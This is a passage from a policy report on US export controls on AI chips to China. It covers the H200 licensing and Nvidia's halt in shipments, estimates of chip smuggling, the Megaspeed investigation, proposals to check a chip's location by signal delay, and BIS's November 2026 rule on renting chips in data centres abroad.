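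The United States granted the first licence, for small quantities, in February 2026. By May, BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved any imports, according to MLex (2026). In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy a limited number of chips for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. The officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running finished models.

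ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. James judged that the chips had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese products had cornered the market.

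Prices and orders suggest that Chinese buyers are still interested in Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, with a total list price of more than $35 billion.

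According to the same report, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval of large imports, while several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. Hong Kong suits such a stockpile because US rules treat it as part of China, but chips stored there have not entered the mainland.

The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips, whereas the stockpile would have cost about $16 billion. Nvidia may still have owned most of the stockpile, or the two anonymous sources for the figure may have been wrong. Either way, the number of H200s in use in mainland China was probably in the tens of thousands, excluding smuggled chips.

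If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would have been about $600 million. Licensed sales to China made up 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. In August, Nvidia (2026) had assumed no revenue from China for data-centre computing products in its forecast for that quarter.

### Nvidia stops shipping

Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no data-centre revenue from China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

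Several events could explain the decision. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned five days earlier. BIS had issued its new rule on remote access the day before. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia also introduced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Beijing's limits alone might have been enough, because the warehouse was already full and Nvidia had little reason to ship more chips.

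The halt was a company decision and did not repeal the January rule, so BIS appears free to keep licensing the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Kress's statement covered only licensed Hopper chips, which leaves open what will happen to the orders for the RTX Pro 5500.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

The strongest case for selling is that Chinese developers will keep writing for CUDA if they can buy Nvidia's chips. Otherwise they will adapt their programs to Huawei's chips and help find and fix faults in Huawei's software. Huawei will also earn money to spend on better chips, and may later offer other countries a cheap alternative to American technology. On this view, the United States should sell chips good enough to keep Chinese customers but well behind its own best. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", Technopolis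 News reported.

This strategy works only if China's government lets its companies become dependent, and Beijing did not allow this. Washington was willing to license the H20 from August 2025, but Nvidia sold almost none. When Beijing admitted some H200s, it steered them towards training and told companies to favour Chinese chips for running models. This gave Chinese developers the help they most needed while protecting Huawei's market for inference chips. Sales on those terms could keep some engineers working in CUDA but would take little revenue from Huawei.

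Whether an Nvidia sale takes business from Huawei also depends on how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei can already sell its whole output, a company that buys an H200 adds to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. The argument that Nvidia's sales hurt Huawei becomes stronger as Huawei's output grows, because Huawei will then have to compete for customers. However, Huawei brought out the 910C during a period of over a year when Nvidia sold the H20 freely in China, which gives some reason to doubt the argument.

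The high prices of late 2026 support one part of the case for selling. After four years of controls and a long campaign by Beijing to promote Chinese chips, companies were still willing to pay three times the old price for an H200 server. Chinese developers were clearly still attached to Nvidia's products. But that attachment had persisted through long periods when they could hardly buy those products legally, so it may last without large official sales.

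To depend on Nvidia, Chinese companies also have to trust its supply. The United States cut off the H20 without warning, then licensed it, and Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 only about three months after the first known Chinese import approvals. A Chinese company that had planned its data centres around either chip would have regretted it. Each interruption makes Huawei a safer choice even if its chips are worse, and Beijing can cite these interruptions when it tells companies to buy Chinese chips.

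### Would refusing sales hold China back?

Opponents of the sales argue that Chinese AI developers lack computing power more than anything else. China has able engineers and plenty of electricity but cannot make enough advanced chips. Each imported H200 eases that shortage, and developers can make up for using older chips by buying more of them. In TPP, 600,000 H200s equal about 68,000 Rubins, or six data centres like the one xAI opened in Memphis in 2024. Even the 200,000 that Beijing reportedly considered would have matched two such data centres.

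The prices are good evidence of a shortage. Beijing's decision to leave 600,000 chips in a warehouse despite that shortage is harder to explain. It may have thought a few years of slower progress were worth accepting to build an industry that Washington could not cut off. It may also have expected Chinese companies to find enough computing power by renting chips abroad. Under either explanation, the H200s would still have been useful to Chinese developers, but Beijing evidently did not consider the shortage an emergency.

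Too few H200s reached China in 2025 and 2026 to show much about how they would have helped Chinese AI. The cost of refusing to license sales is clearer. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026 with almost no Chinese sales. The company did lose money on the H20 write-down, but that was because the ban covered a chip it had already built for China. On this evidence, refusal is the stronger policy for as long as Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand. The main uncertainty is how long that will be.

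### The GAIN AI Act and other bills

The dispute has also divided American companies. In 2025, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, promoted the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill that October.

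The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft supported the bill. Both are large buyers of Nvidia's chips, so they would have gained priority over Chinese competitors. Nvidia said the bill would restrict competition to solve "a problem that does not exist", because the company never deprived American customers in order to serve others. That claim was hard to reconcile with Huang's statement in November 2025 that "cloud GPUs are sold out". It may have been true of the H20, which few American customers wanted, but it was not true of the H200.

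The GAIN AI Act would have given American customers a legal right to be offered chips first, but the White House opposed it and Congress left it out of the final defence bill in December 2025. A month later BIS wrote a similar principle into the H200 rule, which required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. Unlike the bill, the rule relies on the exporter's certificate, and BIS can drop the condition without asking Congress.

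Other bills would restrict the president's power to approve sales. The SAFE CHIPS Act, which senators from both parties introduced four days before Trump's H200 announcement, would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for 30 months for any chips better than those China could already buy. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of AI chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 by a large majority, over Sacks's objections.

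Neither measure stopped the licensed sales of 2026. The defence bill before Congress in December 2026 gives members another chance to act, but its MATCH Act provisions alone would not stop BIS from licensing more H200s.

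## Smuggling and the Megaspeed investigation

By late 2026, licensed sales had probably put only tens of thousands of H200s into use in mainland China. The main estimates suggest that smugglers had already brought in several times as much computing power by the end of 2025. These estimates count restricted chips that physically entered China without a licence. They exclude both the chips that Chinese companies lawfully rent abroad and the TSMC-made dies that reached Huawei.

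### How many chips have smugglers moved?

CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The researchers, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that this data was patchy and probably unreliable.

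The range is wide because the number of sellers and the number of chips each one sells are both guesses. The model uses a range of roughly 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips a year and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million, though both extremes are unlikely under the model.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, produced a newer estimate covering everything smuggled up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median equivalent to 660,000 H100s. It combines two calculations, which should agree because a smuggled chip must first leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China:

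- One starts from indictments and news reports, which together allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100s' worth of chips. It reduces that figure for allegations that may be false, then raises it for smuggling that nobody has detected. The median is 530,000.
- The other applies CNAS's method to the Chinese resale market, with newer evidence. The median is 700,000.

The first calculation depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Assuming 150,000 H100s' worth of the alleged smuggling happened, the true total is about 190,000 if investigators and journalists detect 80 percent of all smuggling, or 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The two calculations roughly agree, but this only mildly supports either one, since both draw on some of the same news reports and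 require a guess about what those reports missed.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range | Share of China's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips, or about 103,000 H100s | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | About 6% of the total at the end of 2025 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100s | 194,000 to 1.3 million | About 16%, counting chips rented abroad |
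| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100s | 290,000 to 1.6 million | About a third; from a fifth to more than half across the range |

The shares in the table use different totals. Epoch AI compares smuggled chips with those that China bought legally or made itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, including chips rented in other countries. Using that total, Epoch AI's median would be 24 percent instead of a third. The two smuggling estimates from ChinaTalk and CNAS are not independent, because ChinaTalk based its estimate on the CNAS one.

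Servers from the American company Supermicro and chips bought by Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list. If Megaspeed could show that it still had all its chips, the list's total would fall from about 282,000 H100s to 171,000. Epoch AI's model allows for that possibility.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third port. Also, not every server contains a restricted chip.

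Nvidia has argued that building data centres from smuggled chips makes little technical or economic sense, because the company provides no support or repairs for them. That probably makes the chips less useful, but people still buy them, and Epoch AI found that smuggled hardware can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

### What prosecutors have charged

In most of the American cases, prosecutors allege that a company outside China bought chips, supposedly for its own use or for an approved customer, and that intermediaries then sent them on to China. Under President Trump, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations, according to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). These are four of the main cases:

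| Case | Main charges | Alleged or admitted scale | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California, August 2025 | Illegal export | Tens of millions of dollars; about 1,600 H100s by Epoch AI's count | Charges against two people |
| Janford Realtor, Florida, November 2025 | Conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering | 400 A100s | Charges against four people |
| Hao Global, Texas, December 2025 | Smuggling and illegal export | At least $160 million of chips exported or prepared for export; 1,776 thought to have reached China | Guilty pleas by the company and its owner; charges against two other people |
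| Supermicro servers, New York, March 2026 | Conspiracy to break export law, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | $2.5 billion of servers sold to an intermediary | Charges against three people, including a Supermicro co-founder |

The Supermicro indictment is by far the largest of these, but it does not allege that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. Epoch AI notes that prosecutors explicitly traced $510 million worth to China in April and May 2025, and alleged that most of the servers the intermediary ordered for the defendants ended up there. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro.

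The guilty pleas in the Texas case are stronger evidence than any of these allegations, but the 1,776 chips involved are less than 0.3 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate. Almost all of the estimated smuggling is therefore unproven in court, though the estimates may be roughly right.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' export controls, but lying to a supplier can break its own laws.

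### Megaspeed's growth and the 50,000-chip gap

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It was once an offshoot of a Chinese games company. It grew rapidly after moving into AI data centres. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) cited Singapore company records showing that Megaspeed's assets rose about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion at the end of 2024. Its revenue rose from nothing in 2023 to $294 million in 2024.

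Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted the servers at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI treats the difference of 50,000 chips as equal to about 111,000 H100s because most of them seem to be from the newer Blackwell generation.

The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove smuggling. Some chips could have been in transit or in storage, or Megaspeed could have sold them lawfully outside China. The import total also covers deliveries up to November 2025, and some may have arrived after Nvidia's count. Megaspeed denies breaking the law and said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illegal exports to China. On 12 November 2026 it promised a "comprehensive census" of its chips and said it had hired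 an American law firm to carry it out. A full count that matched serial numbers to sales records would settle most of the question. But Megaspeed is paying for the work, so the result will be more convincing if BIS or another outside party can check it.

American investigators are also examining who owns Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent is Chinese, suppliers have needed a licence to send it advanced chips since November 2023, even if every chip is still in Malaysia. If its owners are not Chinese, most of its purchases before November 2026 were probably legal at the time, and the case depends on where the chips went and what the sellers knew.

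### The American and Singaporean inquiries

The two departments published this timeline in their joint statement on 17 November 2026:

- **2024:** the Commerce Department opened an investigation after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity.
- **May 2025:** investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
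- **After the inspection:** the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The New York Times had given a different account of why the case changed hands. According to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), the newspaper reported that Commerce stopped its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted investigators and said senior Commerce officials had agreed to this. Commerce officials replied that the senior officials had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered. House Democrats asked Commerce for records of these events by 1 December, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026). In both accounts the Justice Department took over the case, but neither department has published what the agents found in June 2025.

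BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List only in late November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. ChinaTechNews's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that President Trump said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been careful not to upset China. If so, diplomacy caused at least part of the delay.

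The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and sets a presumption of denial for their licences. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) pointed out that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion, not on a finding that diversion had happened. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and said it would pursue all legal avenues.

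Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop AI chip sales at all, because it lacks the footnote that usually extends such listings to foreign-made goods. BIS answered that its existing rules already cover advanced chips made abroad. BIS seems right about the chips, since its foreign direct product rule for them applies worldwide. The missing footnote could matter more for ordinary foreign-made components, which that rule does not cover.

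Singapore's investigation also remains open. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that his government was still talking to American officials and did not want companies to use Singapore as a "conduit" around US controls. As of that date, neither country was known to have charged Megaspeed with a crime.

### Nvidia's chief executive leaves and returns

The inquiry reached Nvidia's leadership because The New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US intelligence agencies believed to be passing information to Beijing. China denies trying to compromise him. He resigned on 12 November, but Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November, after President Trump called for his return.

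Nvidia said that senior US officials had given the board input and that Jensen Huang's return posed no national security risk. Trump, citing the attorney general, said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Both statements came before the investigations had finished. A committee of independent directors is still examining the reported intelligence operation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, has also opened a civil inquiry into Nvidia's disclosures, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026).

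The board has kept the National Security and Export Control Committee that it set up during Huang's absence. Only independent directors sit on it. Nvidia is also looking for its first chief compliance officer, who will report to another board committee rather than to Huang. This should make it harder for managers to overrule a warning about a customer. It gives Nvidia less control over chips that other companies resell than over its direct sales, and Megaspeed reportedly bought from the server maker Aivres as well as from Nvidia.

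### What BIS can check

BIS is a small agency for the job. Its budget was about $191 million in 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. That has to pay for rule-writing, licence reviews and enforcement for goods of every kind, not only chips. The servers in the Supermicro indictment were worth about 13 times the 2025 budget.

BIS's main tool abroad is the end-use check, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether the goods are there and how they are being used. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, although other American officials can also carry out checks. BIS needs the host government's cooperation, which Singapore gave for the Megaspeed inspection. A visit covers only what is on site that day. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants misled inspectors, so even a visit that finds the right number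 of servers may not be conclusive.

The joint statement said that the Trump administration had raised export-control penalties to 18 times their level under President Biden. The increase shows more forceful punishment, but it is weaker evidence that BIS catches more smugglers, because a few large settlements could account for most of it.

CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes spreading enforcement work beyond BIS. The government would certify chip distributors and require approved shipping companies, which would use digital documents and report to BIS. This could catch a false buyer or a diverted shipment. It would be less likely to catch a data centre that accepts its chips as promised and sells them a year later, but reporting by the chips themselves could help with that.

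### How signal delay limits distance

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the reply. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered, and measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

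maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore sends a signal to a chip and gets a reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip could be in a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, but not in China. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre. Part of the route could be a radio link, so a cautious inspector would use the speed of light in air, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The limit would then be 300 kilometres, which still rules out Hainan.

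Congestion, indirect cables and slow processing can only lengthen the delay, so they can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A slow reply is therefore inconclusive. A delay of 40 milliseconds, for example, allows for 4,000 kilometres of fibre, enough to reach either Malaysia or southern China. The method works well only with trusted servers close to the data centres.

The test also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, because anyone who copied the key could answer from somewhere else. A chip that does not reply may be switched off, but if thousands of one customer's chips stopped replying, BIS would know where to send its inspectors. The test cannot identify who is using a chip over a network, so it would not detect a forbidden rental.

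### Nvidia's objections and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has publicly opposed building such controls into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that kill switches and backdoors would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". That is a strong argument against letting anyone disable a chip remotely, but an outsider could not shut down a chip that only signs a reply. Any added function can still have security flaws, and foreign customers may not trust an American promise that the function does nothing else. China's internet regulator cited similar fears when it questioned Nvidia about the H20.

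SIA, the chip companies' association, objected in March 2026 that the proposed tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, said that the company's representatives had responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that let customers track their own chips. Tracking is therefore feasible when customers are honest, but it is harder to build a system that still works when the owner is trying to defeat it.

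Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Commerce could choose signal-based checks, periodic inspections or statements from companies. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal training, objected in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill does not require inspections to be random, so owners could prepare for them. The criticism is still sound. If Commerce chose only scheduled inspections and company statements, the Act would add little to what Commerce already does.

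OpenAI and other leading AI developers support attaching the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 8 December, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law. The committee's version of the Act applies to chips when they are exported or transferred, so it would probably not help to find chips that had already disappeared.

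## Renting AI chips abroad and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan instead of smuggling them into China. These included models that Nvidia could not sell in China at all. The rule of 19 November 2026 required a licence for the largest of these rentals.

### Why a rental was not an export

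US export controls apply to goods, software and technical know-how that move from one place or person to another. A rented chip stays where it is. The customer sends it data and instructions and receives results, none of which are normally controlled.

BIS took this view of cloud computing in its 2009 and 2014 opinions. It treated software in much the same way, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company could let people abroad run a program on its American server if they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

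That position suits AI less well than it suited an engineer renting a few hours of processing to test a design, because a training run produces model weights that the customer can copy and take home. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights never took effect. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

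In May 2025, BIS issued guidance warning that a licence might be needed if a supplier knew that a Chinese customer would use the chips to train models for weapons or military intelligence, according to a summary in the National Law Review. Ordinary commercial training remained legal.

### Three large rentals

Press reports of individual deals give some idea of the scale. The Wall Street Journal reported the Indonesian deal below in November 2025 and the Malaysian one in March 2026, and the Financial Times reported the Japanese one in December 2025. The figures in the last column are calculated as if every chip were an Nvidia B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

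| Chinese customer | Operator and place | Chips reported | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | 2,300 | 5,200 |
| Tencent | Datasection, Osaka | 15,000, with Tencent using a large part | up to 34,000 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 planned | 82,000 |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so ByteDance's planned rentals alone would roughly match all the licensed H200s that had reached mainland China by late 2026. The rented chips were also a generation newer. But journalists tend to find the biggest deals, and ByteDance may not have received everything it planned, so these figures are a poor basis for estimating the total.

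Renting a chip can be hard to distinguish from owning one through another company. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, relayed a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. This was probably legal at the time if Speedmatrix was an independent company selling computing power, but the supplier may have needed a licence if Speedmatrix bought the chips on Alibaba's behalf.

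### The May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries

In its guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that suppliers still needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster explained that exporters had been unsure how much of BIS's earlier guidance still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had restated some of it and BIS stopped enforcing that rule in 2025.

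It did not affect rentals, so a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could still rent thousands of B200s from a Malaysian company across the road.

Rentals arguably deserve more lenient treatment than purchases. A rented chip stays in another country, the American government can press the operator to cut the customer off, and the rent goes to a company that may buy more American chips. A chip that a Chinese company owns is harder to recover. But nobody can recover a model once the customer has trained it and copied the weights.

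### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress doubted that BIS had the power to control rentals under existing law. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, but it would not itself ban any rental. The House had passed a similar bill in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up.

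BIS's November rule covers many of the same rentals without this new power. It controls the chip based on what the data centre will do with it. For chips already in place, it relies on an older definition of a transfer, which includes a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country. Wiley therefore concluded that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

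The Act would still add to BIS's powers by giving it direct control over remote access. The November rule applies to data centres "wherever located", but its licence requirement depends on an export, a reexport or a transfer abroad. It therefore seems not to cover a data centre in Virginia that buys chips from an American supplier and rents them to a Chinese company, which the Act would cover. The Act would also give BIS a clearer legal basis for controlling chips that were already serving Chinese customers when the rule came out, since their use has not changed.

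### What the rule requires

*US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported at the end of August that Washington was considering such a control and that it could mean more compliance work for cloud providers in Southeast Asia. BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations on the role of the Treasury and the National Security Council: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

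A supplier needs a licence if it knows at the time of sale that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than the permitted amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to ask. The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by renting to a Singaporean reseller if it knows that the reseller's customer is Chinese.

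**The threshold.** The permitted amount is 12 million TPP. In Nvidia's chips, that is:

- **H100:** 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 chips
- **B200:** 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 chips

The Indosat deal would be about seven times the threshold, and ByteDance's Malaysian plan more than a hundred times. The combined computing power of linked data centres counts towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole.

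The data-centre control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers a lesser threat to national security.

**Existing services.** A data centre that was already renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it continues without one, it risks "future export restrictions". This penalty may have been chosen because it is legally difficult to regulate chips whose use has not changed. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments of this kind were lawful. The threat is still serious, because an operator that loses access to new Nvidia chips will soon be unable to compete.

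Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who rents the chips. Sales to companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, subject to monthly reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. A separate clause gives 30 days of conditional relief to shipments already on their way.

BIS will review applications under the data-centre control case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want to own chips outside China. The law therefore still favours renting over buying, but by much less than before.

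### A data centre in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company plans a data centre in Johor with 2,000 B200s that will be delivered in January 2027. An American software company will rent 1,500 of them and a Chinese AI developer will rent 300, leaving 200 spare.

The supplier needs a licence for all 2,000 chips because the buyer is Malaysian, even though most of the computing power will go to an American tenant. If the American company bought its own 1,500 chips and rented only floor space and electricity, the exemption should cover those chips. If a company like Microsoft owned the whole site, the destination would not trigger a licence requirement for any chip there.

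The Chinese tenant raises a separate issue, and the answer is the same for a Malaysian and an American owner:

| What Chinese companies rent | TPP | Licence needed for this use? |
|---|---|---|
| One developer rents 300 chips | 300 × 36,000 = 10.8 million | No |
| It takes the 200 spare chips as well | 500 × 36,000 = 18 million | Yes, before the change |
| It rents 300 chips in Johor and 100 at a linked site in Singapore | 400 × 36,000 = 14.4 million | Yes |
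| It rents 300 in Johor and 100 at a site with no link | 10.8 million and 3.6 million | No |
| It rents 300 in Johor, and an unrelated Chinese company rents 100 there | 14.4 million between them | Unclear |

The last row depends on whether an operator has to add up the computing power it provides to all its Chinese customers. The opening part of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" from the countries concerned, which suggests counting each customer separately. But Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies" and suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves them from the capacity that serves other customers. An operator with many small Chinese tenants would be safer counting their computing power together until BIS clarifies this.

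### What a company can do below the threshold

DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. On 760 H800s, the same run would take about five months. A Chinese company that can wait that long can therefore still rent enough chips to train a model of late-2024 quality.

The most advanced models need far more. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The limit rules out frontier training at any single site without affecting most ordinary commercial customers.

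A company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Training one model across all of them would be slow and awkward, because the chips would have to exchange results over long distances. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, because each site can serve different users independently. The threshold therefore restricts training more than use, although BIS says it wants to restrict both.

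### Malaysia and the other four countries

Lenders reacted before BIS acted. About half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had halted by 13 November, the day after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over the Megaspeed affair, according to bankers cited in Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). Shares in Malaysian companies exposed to data centres fell once the rule was public. MN Holdings lost as much as 19 percent during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

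Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators the next day to comply. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that he would inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements once Washington had explained them, and that he wanted clarification on licensing and on services to third parties. He said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) also described companies' need for guidance and support.

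Two weeks later Johari was more critical, telling parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the rules because they had no proper records of who was buying the chips. He had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim addressed parliament on the same day, 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that he would accept a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but not one that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Neither condition concerns the November rule, which controls AI chips entering Malaysia and the renting of computing power there. Anwar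 seems to have been describing wider trade negotiations, and his remarks leave open how far Malaysia would help enforce limits on Chinese tenants.

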